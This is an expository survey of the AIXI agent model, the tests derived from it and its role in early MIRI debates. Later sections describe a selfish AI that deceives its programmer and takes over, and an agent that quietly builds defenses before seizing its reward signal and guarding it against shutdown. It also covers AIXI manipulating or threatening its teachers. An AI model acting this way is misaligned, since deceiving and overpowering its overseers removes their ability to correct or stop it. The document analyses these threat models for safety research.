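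A two-step game based on one of Kim and Lee's proofs shows how such an agent can improve. Choosing 1 both times earns a reward of 1, choosing 1 and then something else earns 0, and starting with anything else earns 0.3. At first, the agent's second choice is often wrong, so opening with 1 looks like a poor move. But the agent sometimes opens with 1 anyway through random exploration, and it learns that choosing 1 again earns the most. Once it reliably chooses 1 the second time, opening with 1 leads to a reward of nearly 1, and its predictions rise to match. The improvement works backwards from the end of the game, as planning does, but the agent has to play many times.

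This can fail if the agent learns only by watching someone else. Suppose the other player opens with 1 but follows it with a second 1 only 15% of the time. AIQI correctly predicts an average reward of 0.15 for opening with 1 and 0.3 for the alternatives, so it chooses an alternative. An agent that plans could work out from the same records that choosing 1 twice would earn a reward of 1. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI can fail in this way even when AIXI would succeed.

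When AIQI controls its own actions, its shortfall from the best possible value provably stays within any chosen tolerance eventually. If values range from 0 to 1, the tolerance is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the proof's conditions allow a random action in at most one cycle in 1,000 and require predictions of total reward over 66 cycles. AIXI has no such guarantee because it is deterministic, and no deterministic agent can achieve the guarantee in every computable environment with a tolerance below 1/4. But AIQI's guarantee, like BayesExp's, doesn't count the loss from falling into an inescapable trap.

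The proof assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the true probabilities of its own future rewards. Those probabilities depend on how AIQI acts, which depends on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that refer to the device itself. They also proved a similar result for a version of Self-AIXI that sometimes acts at random. Catt and colleagues' original proof for Self-AIXI relied on assumptions that Cole Wyeth criticized as unjustified.

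Kim and Lee combined AIQI with context tree weighting and compared it with Monte Carlo AIXI on rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. Over eight runs of each game, AIQI did better for the same computing time. Monte Carlo AIXI ran 200 simulations per action in the first two games, but Kim and Lee reduced this to 40 in the grid to keep the running time manageable. They acknowledge that Monte Carlo AIXI can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computing. The result supports AIQI as the more computationally efficient method in these three games, which are all much smaller than Pac-Man.

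### Turning the score into a test

A practical version of the Legg–Hutter score needs a finite set of environments and a limit on how long each one runs. In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" test, which an examiner can stop at any point and still get a score. The test starts with simple environments and short sessions, then adjusts the complexity according to how well the agent does. Rewards and punishments balance, so an agent acting at random can expect a score of 0. The test's measure of complexity includes running time, which makes it computable.

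In 2011, Legg and Veness estimated the score more directly by generating environments as random programs in a very small programming language and averaging each agent's reward over them. Random generation produces short programs more often, so the sample roughly follows the simplicity weights without anyone having to calculate them. Monte Carlo AIXI scored highest, ahead of several simpler learning programs, and an agent that acted at random came last. This is the order one would expect, but complicated tasks rarely turn up in the sample, so they hardly affect the result, as is also true of the score itself.

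Also in 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a simplified version of the anytime test to 20 people and to Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a table of the estimated future reward of each action. The test used seven environments of three to nine cells each. Two objects moved between the cells in a repeating pattern, one leaving rewards and the other leaving punishments. The people and the program got similar scores, which is consistent with Legg and Hutter's suggestion that people might not score far above some learning algorithms. But Q-learning could do almost nothing else that the people could, so the result is evidence against using these environments as a test of general intelligence.

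### The 2026 C-test for language models

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, returned to the C-test of 1998, in which a machine has to continue a sequence. The October 2026 version, C-test ONE, uses sequences such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, which are the first letters of the chemical symbols of the elements in order. It is meant to measure difficulty without relying on how many people or machines answer correctly, so that it can include questions no current system can solve.

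The measure of difficulty comes from Leonid Levin. It adds the length of a program in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps the program takes, so a 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a difficulty of 30 bits. A systematic search for that program would take up to about 2³⁰ steps, and each extra bit of difficulty doubles that maximum. In C-test ONE, the reference machine is a small language model and the programs are hints, usually in plain English. The model's probabilities determine a hint's length, so a word with a probability of 1/8 adds three bits. If the model can continue the sequence without a hint, the difficulty depends only on the number of steps.

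Every question must also have one clearly simplest answer. The sequence a, b, b, c, c doesn't, because it might continue with c, if each letter appears one more time than the letter before it, or with d, if every letter after a appears twice.

Another language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote 151 sequences. Of these, 107 had rules that gave consistent results, and 71 of those had no comparably simple rival answer. The main reference model, Qwen3-14B, could continue 51 of the 71 correctly, with a hint if necessary. Twelve language models then had to give the next five terms of each sequence without hints.

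Success fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. The length of the hint alone gave a correlation of −0.78, so including the number of steps added little. Hernández-Orallo also estimated each model's ability from its results. For the ten models that appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, these estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the index. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a fitted success rate above two thirds for questions of up to 129 bits and below one third beyond 190 bits. The hardest question was rated at 380 bits. A weak model can therefore help to set questions that much stronger ones usually fail, because checking a rule is easier than finding it.

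Few questions were hard enough to reach the top of the scale, so the evidence there is limited. Three of the 51 questions turned out to have a simpler reading than the intended one, though removing flawed questions strengthened the correlation to −0.84. Gemini 3.6 Flash helped write the test and also took it.

C-test ONE does not estimate the Legg–Hutter score. It measures prediction rather than action, since an answer has no effect on the rest of the sequence. It also rates a question by how hard the solution is to find, whereas Legg and Hutter weight an environment by how simple it is to describe. Hernández-Orallo argues that under their weights, simple and uninteresting environments dominate the result. Using a language model as the reference machine ties simplicity to human language and culture, which makes the choice of machine less arbitrary for a test that people will interpret. But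 the results depend on which reference model is used. The smaller Qwen3-8B certified only 32 questions. With a third model, Phi-4-reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's one-third threshold was 178 bits instead of 190.

### Does pretraining approximate universal prediction?

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026, uses the Legg–Hutter score without trying to calculate it. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as better than large groups of experts at virtually everything. Its guide to ASI is what tens of thousands of experts could do working together on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. From the score, it takes the idea of a continuous scale on which an agent rises by succeeding at a wider range of tasks. Without calculated scores, this idea is enough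 to rank ASI above AGI but not to compare two similar systems.

*From AGI to ASI* also points out that AIXI is a learning method, so the right comparison is with a language model's design and training procedure rather than with a finished model. A finished model has already seen a vast amount of data, so a fair comparison with one would give AIXI the same data first. A more specialized method may still beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks.

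*From AGI to ASI* connects AIXI to current AI through pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Training minimizes a penalty, which is 1 bit if the model gave the correct continuation a probability of 1/2, 2 bits if it gave 1/4, and so on. The total penalty is also the length to which the model could compress the text. Solomonoff's predictor incurs a total penalty of at most K bits on a sequence whose shortest program has K bits. The paper therefore describes pretraining as a resource-limited approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. It adds that, according to the work on Self-AIXI and AIQI, a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does. Explicit search and planning could supply the rest.

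Both kinds of predictor minimize the same penalty, but Solomonoff's guarantee comes from averaging over every program, and a network of limited size lacks it. The argument assumes that the network can represent the right patterns and that training will find them. Text is also mostly a record of what other people did, and *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that such records can be insufficient for learning to make decisions. AIQI has the same problem when it learns by watching another player.

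*From AGI to ASI* says its theoretical case for the current approach is incomplete and inconclusive, and lists continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of today's models. It also says the theory behind AIXI is arguably not the main driver of modern AI. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which explains the limits of engines but not how to build a modern one.

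## How did AIXI enter the Singularity Institute's reasoning?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opened in 2000, the year Hutter published AIXI. Its research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky came to argue that a capable enough AI would pursue whatever goal was built into it, and could wipe out humanity in the process. AIXI looks like a mathematical model of such a machine. The surviving messages and papers suggest that Yudkowsky held most of these views before his debates about AIXI and then used it to argue for them, rather than getting them from Hutter.

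### What did the Institute believe in 2001?

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) set out the Institute's early position at nearly book length. A "Friendly" AI was one whose actions benefit people and don't harm them. Yudkowsky thought an AI might very quickly improve far beyond the human level, so he rejected any safeguard that works only while the AI is weak or believes something false. He was already arguing about this speed around October 2000. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, he reported that the AI developer Ben Goertzel expected a slow rise within a human economy, and he hoped to persuade Goertzel at least to design for the faster case.

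The 2001 book also describes the kind of disaster that the Institute later became known for warning about. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and it converts the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity. Yudkowsky presented this scenario as a skeptic's objection and didn't find it decisive. He wrote that everyone who hears the story recognizes the outcome as unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood how people make that judgment might need no special restrictions. He later abandoned this optimism.

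Yudkowsky also argued that an AI doesn't need anything like pleasure or pain to learn. In one example, an AI's goal is to cause a loud noise. It has observed lightning followed by thunder, and assigns an 80% probability to the hypothesis that flashes of light cause the noise. If the hypothesis is true, a flash works 95% of the time. The AI values a noise at 100 and flashing its monitor at −1, so a flash has an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 − 1 = 75. The AI flashes the monitor and detects no noise. Out of 100 equally likely cases, silence would follow in 4 where the hypothesis is true and in all 20 where it is false, so the probability of the hypothesis falls to 4/24, or about 17%. Another try still has an expected gain of about 15. After a second failure, the probability is about 1% and the expected gain is negative, so the AI stops.

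AIXI revises its beliefs in much the same way, but its goal is the feedback itself. In Yudkowsky's design, the goal is something in the world, and feedback is evidence about which actions achieve it.

The book used the term "wireheading" for what can go wrong when a system confuses the two. The system raises its reward signal by interfering with how the signal is produced or received, instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. Yudkowsky called it a fallacy to suppose that every AI must end up wireheading. An AI with a goal in the world would judge a future breakdown of its goal system by its present goals, and would see it as a fault to prevent.

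Yudkowsky knew that a badly designed system could still cheat its own measure of success, because Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done so. Eurisko invented and scored its own rules of thumb, and Lenat reported in 1983 that one rule had earned nearly the highest possible score of 999. His team found that whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat stopped such tricks by protecting a small part of the code that the program could not modify. Yudkowsky called this kind of failure the oldest problem in Friendly AI, and his worry about it came from a source much older than AIXI.

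### The first discussions of Hutter's paper

On April 24, 2002, Hutter presented his paper on the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied the next day in *Re: decision theory papers* (Dai 2002). He noted that in Hutter's model the agent's real objectives must be encoded in the environment, which evaluates the agent's actions and gives the reward. An agent more intelligent than its evaluator can exploit the evaluator's weaknesses and collect reward without achieving anything, much as drug users do. Assuming a sufficiently intelligent evaluator only moves the problem elsewhere.

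Dai wanted to put the evaluation inside the agent, and to let the agent have objectives about the actual state of the environment as well as about what it perceives. Otherwise, Dai argued, the model can't explain why people care about things they will never see, such as events after their deaths. Dai expected this to be very difficult because it would require a theory of what goes on inside arbitrary programs. In the message, Dai anticipated much of the later criticism of AIXI, but discussed only Hutter's model and didn't mention the Institute.

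Goertzel was more interested in what AIXI implied for people building AI. In November 2002, he argued on the artificial general intelligence (AGI) mailing list that if intelligence means maximizing some quantity through behavior, then Hutter's work shows that the remaining problem is time and memory. He sketched a program that records everything it has experienced, searches all programs up to a certain length for the one with the highest expected score, installs it, and repeats. He also said that AIXItl is as intelligent as any program of the same length, up to constant factors. This is stronger than Hutter's theorem, which covers only the rewards that programs can justify claiming.

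Hutter kept part of this discussion on his website as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. The excerpts discuss feasibility rather than danger. Goertzel thought the constants might be so large that AIXItl would not be a practical way to build an AI. Another contributor estimated that the computation required would grow slowly enough to allow human-level AI on ordinary chips.

### What changed Yudkowsky's mind in 2002?

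In two essays from 2008, Yudkowsky described a reversal in his thinking. In 2001 he had regarded work on Friendly AI as a precaution, and wasn't sure that a superintelligence could fill its part of the universe with something as pointless as paperclips. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates the change to late 2002, when he concluded, looking back, that an AI design he had proposed in 1997 would have killed everyone.

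In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky traced the insight to a science fiction story he was trying to write. The story involved a physical effect that forces a certain outcome to occur, and so also forces whatever events lead up to it. The effect wasn't intelligent and hadn't evolved, yet it steered the future, as human intelligence and natural selection do. From these three examples he formed the general idea of an "optimization process" that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. Such a process needs a model linking actions to outcomes and a utility function that ranks the outcomes. With a different utility function, it would steer the future somewhere else. He realized that his 1997 design would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

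This description fits AIXI closely, but it fits any agent that maximizes expected utility. Yudkowsky could have seen Hutter's work by then, since Goertzel discussed it on the AGI list that November. His account of the change doesn't mention AIXI, but it is a recollection from six years later, and he warned that he was unsure of the order of events. None of this evidence shows that AIXI influenced him.

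### The AGI-list debate of February 2003

Goertzel was developing an AI system called Novamente. He had praised "Creating Friendly AI", but he doubted that anyone could yet work out a theory of machine morality, or that developers needed one to proceed safely. He expected to learn what was necessary by experimenting with AI systems. In February 2003, Yudkowsky summarized this plan on the AGI list as giving a young AI the right feedback on moral questions and learning about AI morality while raising it. Goertzel called the summary almost right, but said that Yudkowsky had understated his uncertainty, since a systematic theory might turn out to be necessary.

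Yudkowsky replied that experience could not reliably show whether a theory was necessary, because some mistakes produce no warning. His example was a programmer who believes that morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI's intelligence can grow only steadily. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI, tells it that cooperation serves its interests, and punishes it when it misbehaves. The training seems to work because the AI depends on the programmer, so cooperation really does serve its interests. Once it is intelligent enough, the AI sees that it would gain more by turning people into computing hardware than by trading with them. Knowing what the programmer expects to hear, it offers a reassuring theory of cooperation between humans and AIs. It then asks for permission to experiment with proteins to design a better antibiotic, and a year later it has turned the solar system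 into one large computer.

AIXI entered the argument as a way to settle disagreements about informal plans for AI. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he pointed out a flaw in such a plan, its defender could answer that the system would have an extra feature to deal with it. For example, he had told Bill Hibbard, who later criticized the Legg–Hutter score, that reinforcement alone would not make an AI friendly. By Yudkowsky's account, Hibbard told him he had overlooked an algorithm for working out which past actions deserve credit for a reward. AIXI was "an acid test of your intuitions" because its definition is complete, so nobody could claim that it had an extra feature to fix a flaw.

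Yudkowsky then asked Goertzel to suppose that Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's strategy, if applied to AIXI, would appear to succeed and then wipe out the human species, and that Goertzel had not seen this coming. Would Goertzel count that as a practice loss and admit that he wasn't ready to build an AI more intelligent than people? The failure Yudkowsky had in mind follows from AIXI's goal of maximizing reward. AIXI would behave well while people controlled its reward, and take control of the reward once it could.

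Goertzel answered that he had not thought very hard about AIXI and was typing quickly between other tasks. He said that what he noticed or missed about AIXI in a few spare moments revealed little about what his team would notice in Novamente, which they understood far better. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't thought hard about AIXI either, but claimed to have spotted three fundamental differences as soon as he read the definition. He held that anyone who couldn't see what made AIXI deadly didn't know how to make Novamente safe.

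Yudkowsky's test works well for plans that consist only of rewarding the right behavior. Such a plan isn't limited to any kind of system, so a single system on which it fails is a counterexample, and its defender has to name a feature that would prevent the failure in other systems. But the test can't show that Novamente would have failed, since Novamente might have had such a feature. Goertzel was also right that overlooking a flaw in an unfamiliar formalism is weak evidence about how well someone understands their own design. However, he didn't answer the main question, because he named no feature of Novamente that would prevent the failure.

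Goertzel also said that nothing Yudkowsky had published showed that safe AI had no significant chance of arising by accident. Yudkowsky agreed. He based his claim that it had no such chance on a theory he had not written down. He said that a moral AI must contain some critical string of information, which has to come from existing humans or from an impossibly exact repetition of human evolution, and which is too long to appear by chance. The universal prior also gives long strings a low probability, but Yudkowsky did not estimate the string's length, so readers could not check his conclusion. He had also warned that a well-meaning programmer would miss the danger until too late, but he said this depended on the kinds of mistakes people make and that no one could formally prove it.

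Shane Legg also joined the debate, over a different claim. Yudkowsky had said that humans can easily solve some physically possible problems that AIXI can't, such as a game against a copy of oneself, and Goertzel didn't believe it. Legg guessed that Yudkowsky meant rewarding the agent for correctly judging statements like Kurt Gödel's, which are true but unprovable in a given formal system if that system is consistent. Yudkowsky said no, because although AIXItl might begin with rules that matched the formal system, it would look for better ones after losing reward on a Gödel statement. He expected it to outperform people with comparable resources at this task. He considered AIXI a very powerful learner, but objected to its goal and its picture of its own situation.

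### The dispute with Bill Hibbard

In 2001, Hibbard proposed building AI that loves people. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, rewarding them when people are happy and punishing them when people are unhappy. In May 2003, he posted a critique of the Institute's approach, objecting that it left the definition of friendliness to programmers, which he thought would let wealthy organizations choose values that suited them. He also thought it relied too much on Bayesian reasoning and too little on learning from reward. He argued that safety depends on an AI's values, and that its reasoning only has to be accurate. Schoon objected that an AI could hack the values themselves (*Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, 2003).

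The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In it he quoted Hibbard's proposal and asked whether a superintelligence built that way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny picture from a human face. He also accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning with one primitive type of neural network. Hibbard saw reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and he pointed out that Legg and Hutter used it too.

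Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that an AI is its own code, so it doesn't inspect that code and return it to its programmers if the code does something they didn't want. Early on, the AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody has occasion to teach it that they don't count. Once it is powerful enough to make them, people's frowns are too few to outweigh them.

This answers the charge of contradiction, because a machine can know that a picture isn't a person and still have a value system that gives the picture some credit. Suppose the value system scores each smiling person at 0.99 and each tiny picture at 0.01, and adds up the scores. Ten billion happy people are then worth 9.9 billion, while ten trillion pictures are worth 100 billion. Better recognition helps only if it is part of the value system, and even then the score for every possible imitation has to be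 practically zero. However, the example assumes that the AI adds up scores without limit, which Hibbard had not specified.

In Hibbard's newer design, from 2004, the AI would keep learning what counts as a person and as happiness, with corrections from the people it currently recognized. Unlike the earlier design, this one would let people correct mistakes that nobody had foreseen when the AI was young, though Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. But the corrections would come only from those the AI recognized as people, so an error about who counts could also change whose corrections it accepted.

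Yudkowsky wrote in his message that he would have liked to use AIXI as "a mathematically clear example of a similar FAI [Friendly AI] problem" in the chapter, which presented one of the Institute's best-known arguments. He left it out because it would have taken too much space to introduce, and because in his experience most AI academics had trouble understanding it. He thought AIXI was the only proposal rigorous enough that its inventor, Hutter, couldn't escape criticism by appealing to a different algorithm.

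In an email of June 7, 2006, Hibbard still objected that Yudkowsky had shown no general problem, only specific systems that fail trivially. That was a fair complaint about the published example, and an analysis of AIXI would have answered it better than the smiley faces did. Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in the essay *Magical Categories*, where he again quoted Hibbard's remark about contradictory assumptions.

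### How did the Institute's papers use AIXI?

Yudkowsky seems never to have published the full critique of AIXI that some of his readers expected. In early 2011, someone asked for it on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, and another reader pointed to the 2003 mailing-list posts.

Peter de Blanc, of the mathematics department at Temple University, made more technical use of the theory in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), which he wrote "in association with" the Institute. He studied agents that, like AIXI, consider every computable environment and compare policies by their expected utility, and asked what happens if there is no limit to how much utility an agent can get.

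Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it will ever see, and for every n some n-bit hypothesis predicts 2ⁿ paperclips. Each of these hypotheses has weight 2⁻ⁿ, so it adds 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected utility, and because there are infinitely many of them, the sum is infinite. Short programs can predict far more paperclips than that, because enormous numbers can have very short descriptions. De Blanc's proof constructs a series of environments whose utilities repeatedly exceed anything a computer could calculate from their position in the series, while their probabilities stay above a lower bound that a computer can calculate. Infinitely many of these environments therefore each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility.

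If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, and if it has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. The agent then has no basis for preferring one action to another. AIXI avoids this if each reward has a maximum and the agent counts a finite number of cycles. Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward also prevents it. The result matters more for people who would replace reward with an open-ended goal, as the Institute wanted to do. De Blanc also doubted his own assumption that utility depends on perceptions. He compared it to assuming that someone cares about their perception of their family and friends rather than the people themselves. Dai had made a similar point in 2002.

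The Institute also used Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) wanted a notion of intelligence that doesn't suggest honesty, modesty or any other human virtue. They took Legg's informal version, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and called it "optimization power". A machine with a lot of it would be very good at making paperclips if that was its goal, and the definition doesn't imply that it would ever decide it had made enough.

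Muehlhauser and Helm rejected the formula, however. It covers only goals that can be expressed as rewards from an environment, whereas they wanted to include goals about the state of the world. It also separates the agent from the environment, so it leaves out the physical limits on the agent's computation and the resources it uses. In a footnote, they added that the dangerous machines they had in mind were AIs with utility functions over states of the world, not reward maximizers, and they cited work by Hibbard, among others, for this design. A reward maximizer might seize its own reward, and might never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware.

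Their case for danger rested on a thought experiment and on evidence about human values, and it would be the same without Hutter's mathematics. They imagined an all-powerful genie that takes instructions literally and enforces a single moral theory throughout the universe. If told to maximize pleasure, the genie might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating its most pleasant experience forever. They supported the point with evidence from moral philosophy and neuroscience that human values are complicated and hard to specify.

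Legg was friendly with the Institute but critical of it. In a 2008 comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he called it risky to try to solve the problem of friendliness before building a powerful AI. He argued that anyone who tried this without a concrete design would probably miss important things, and that it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so someone else would build one first. Another commenter replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner.

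### Karnofsky's "tool AI"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was skeptical of the Institute's research. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), he asked Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute, whether it had produced any papers or tools likely to make AI friendly. Tallinn knew only part of its work, and thought its most important contribution was pointing out the problem.

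In May 2012, Karnofsky published a long critique. One of his main objections was that the Institute had overlooked the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps calculates and displays the best route but doesn't drive the car. A "tool AI" could likewise work out the best plan for some purpose, explain it, and leave people to decide whether to carry it out.

Yudkowsky replied in June that such a tool sounds safe mainly because it is described in English. To build a program that describes the consequences of a plan, he argued, someone has to define mathematically which consequences matter and what counts as a good description, and that requires much of the same work as making an agent friendly. He again used AIXI as an example of an agent defined precisely enough to examine.

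The AIXI equation outputs the best action, and a programmer could have the computer print that action instead of performing it. If the equation still calculates reward as though the action will be carried out, the printed advice is what AIXI would have done, and it is safe only if the reader can tell what the plan would lead to. If the equation instead treats the printed message as the action, the program will choose whichever message gets it the most reward from the reader's response, so it is still an agent, acting through messages. Karnofsky's proposal adds a human check, which is valuable when people can understand the plans, but someone would still have to specify what the plans should aim for.

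### Does an uncomputable agent tell us anything about real machines?

Many readers doubted that AIXI, which nobody can build, has any bearing on safety. In one LessWrong debate, a skeptic argued that it makes more sense to look at trends in real software, which has become better at doing what people intend, than to extrapolate from an unworkable model. On this view, an AI is an existential danger only if it is better than people at preventing errors. To build such an AI, people would first have to become dramatically better at preventing errors themselves, and then they wouldn't make a catastrophic mistake.

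The last step is weak because people who can make a program achieve its goal reliably may still choose the wrong goal. Eurisko's self-promoting rule, for example, was very successful by the program's own measure.

A defender in the same debate said that a working approximation of AIXI, Monte Carlo AIXI, was already available for download and needed only a planet's worth of computing power to become superhuman. When the skeptics doubted that this would be enough, the defender pointed out that human brains manage with far less. Brains show that general intelligence is possible with modest resources, but they don't show that speeding up Monte Carlo AIXI would achieve it. More computing power would let the program simulate more futures, but its models would still base their predictions on only a fixed number of recent bits.

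Another skeptic, commenting on the Institute in 2012, said that a mathematical proof that AIXI would "go evil" would change his opinion at once, and that Yudkowsky had already had nine years to produce one. Someone replied that it is easy to specify what AIXI will do, but that proving people don't want it requires a formal statement of what people want, which is the unsolved problem. This does not fully justify the lack of a proof, because proving that AIXI would disable its off switch or deceive its operators under stated conditions does not require a complete theory of human values.

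Hutter later gave a defense similar to Yudkowsky's of 2003. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), which he co-wrote, describes another well-defined agent that no one can run in practice. It argues that "future AI" is an informal idea, and that safety analysis would be "hand-waving" unless researchers replaced that idea with a definite algorithm. Hutter and his co-authors hope that the features that make the ideal agent safe will carry over to practical agents.

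Whether a conclusion about AIXI applies to a smaller program depends on what causes the behavior. Suppose an agent can earn 0.5 per cycle by cooperating with its operators, or earn nothing for 20 cycles while it prepares to take control of its reward and then earn 1 per cycle. Over m cycles, cooperation earns 0.5m and the takeover earns m − 20, so the takeover is better when m exceeds 40. Monte Carlo AIXI, which planned at most 12 cycles ahead in its test games, would cooperate. An AIXI that had a long horizon and understood the situation would take control of its reward. Although AIXI does not reliably show how the small program behaves now, it is a good guide to how that behavior would change if someone improved the program's planning and left its goal alone. Testing the small program would not reveal this change in advance, which is the silent failure that Yudkowsky described to Goertzel.

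The skeptics are therefore right that AIXI can't show when a real machine will become dangerous, or whether it will have a goal of this kind. Uncomputability is a weaker objection to claims about what a given goal would reward if the agent were better at pursuing it. Some of AIXI's faults would also remain in a computable version. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI*, AIXI treats the world as something outside it that sends it experiences, but any computable approximation would be a physical object in the world.

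### Did AIXI change the Institute's views?

AIXI seems to have done little to change the Institute's conclusions about danger. Yudkowsky said in 2003 that he had recognized AIXI's main differences as soon as he read its definition. He could do so because he already had a theory to compare it with, which had convinced him that safe AI would not arise by accident. AIXI gave him a system that both sides of an argument could inspect, and he could use it to make his case against training by reward more precisely than he could with Eurisko or the selfish AI. Part of his theory remained unpublished, so nobody can rule out some earlier influence.

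AIXI had a larger effect on the Institute's research. In October 2013, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that civilization wasn't dealing with AI friendliness on its own, so the Institute would have to, starting with people who could map out the theoretical problems (Open Philanthropy, *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013). In its 2014 research agenda, the Institute treated AIXI as a solution for an agent with unlimited computing power and looked for what it leaves out. That year, the Institute's Nate Soares wrote in the discussion of his post *Failures of an embodied AIXI* that "AGI is not reduced to building better and better approximations of AIXI". He considered this claim weak and obvious, but if it is true, more computing power won't supply what AIXI lacks. The Institute chose several of its research problems, such as how an agent can reason about a world that contains it, by looking at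 what Hutter's equation omits.

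## Would AIXI take control of its own reward signal?

The AIXI equation adds up the rewards in each possible future and contains no other description of the agent's goal. If a designer rewards a robot for cleaning a room, cleaning affects the calculation only because it tends to bring reward. The reward reaches the agent through physical equipment, such as a camera, a cable and a person with a button, all of which are part of the environment. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict reward from actions, so they include some in which rewiring the cable gives the maximum reward in every later cycle. If these programs have enough weight and cleaning would bring less reward, AIXI rewires the cable.

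Taking control of one's own reward signal is called wireheading. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traces the term to rats that stopped eating because they could stimulate their brains' pleasure centers through a wire.

Wireheading means taking control of the reward signal itself, which is different from exploiting a badly written reward. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give an example of the second, in which a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles learns to drive in circles. The robot's sensors and reward work as designed, but the designer rewarded the wrong thing. A better rule, such as rewarding the robot only for covering new ground, would fix that, but it would not stop a robot that can overwrite the number the rule produces.

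The argument depends on what AIXI predicts. If the horizon is short, tampering may look too unpromising to try, like action B in the exploration example, and a dogmatic prior could make AIXI avoid it forever. AIXI also can't tamper if none of its actions affect the equipment. But learning what the designer wanted would not stop it, because the designer's intentions matter in the equation only if they affect expected reward.

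### Why would it guard the signal?

A machine that did nothing but receive its maximum reward would be useless rather than dangerous, and its owners would repair the signal or switch the machine off. Either would reduce AIXI's reward, so AIXI would plan for both.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 cycles left and earns a reward of 0.5 per cycle by doing its task. If it seizes the reward signal, it earns 1 per cycle, but each cycle carries a 1% chance that people permanently end its reward. Alternatively, before seizing the signal, it can spend 100 cycles building defenses, unnoticed and earning nothing, to cut this risk to 0.01% per cycle.

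| Plan | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Do the task | 500 |
| Seize the signal at once | about 100 |
| Build defenses, then seize the signal | about 861 |

People matter in this calculation only because they might interfere with the signal. Harming them is not the agent's goal, but it gets more reward by making sure they can't interfere. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) reviews the arguments that AIXI would seek arbitrary power, including power over people, for this reason. Yudkowsky argued in 2003 that AIXI would take control of its reward. The LessWrong wiki entry *Delusion Box* describes his argument as similar to Ring and Orseau's.

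With these numbers, an AIXI that could not yet build the defenses would do the task and appear safe, because seizing the signal without them is the worst of the three plans.

### What did Hutter say about it?

Hutter's early papers describe conditions that could lead to this problem. In 2003, he wrote that people would decide what earns reward, but that this one-way teaching would not prevent the agent from becoming more intelligent than its environment, which includes the people who give the reward.

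According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hutter's 2005 book discusses the possibility that AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from people, might increase that reward by manipulating or threatening them. Hibbard accepted that his own 2001 proposal, to reward an AI when people look and sound happy, has this weakness, since the AI might alter people so that they express more happiness. He illustrated the danger with an agent that first earns reward by helping someone, then performs brain surgery on that person so that the reward comes whether or not it helps.

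In 2012, Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain, released into society. Its reward would combine its own condition, such as its battery level, with rewards and punishments from a teacher. He listed questions that he thought people should investigate before trying this. One was whether the robot would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward, and he gave no reason to think it wouldn't. Another was whether it would "take drugs", meaning hack its reward system. He answered "Likely no", because the drug would kill it and its long-term reward would be small, but he referred readers to Ring and Orseau for another view. He left open whether pure reward maximizers would be friendly or psychopaths and killers, and suggested that much would depend on their upbringing.

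Hutter's reason for expecting AIXI not to take drugs applies only to careless wireheading. In the example above, seizing the signal at once is worse than doing the task because the reward soon ends, but an agent that secures its survival first avoids this problem. Hutter later accepted the stronger conclusion that AIXI would eventually take control of its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which he co-wrote in 2020, states that nobody can make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks, "given its eventual degeneration into reward hijacking".

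### The delusion box

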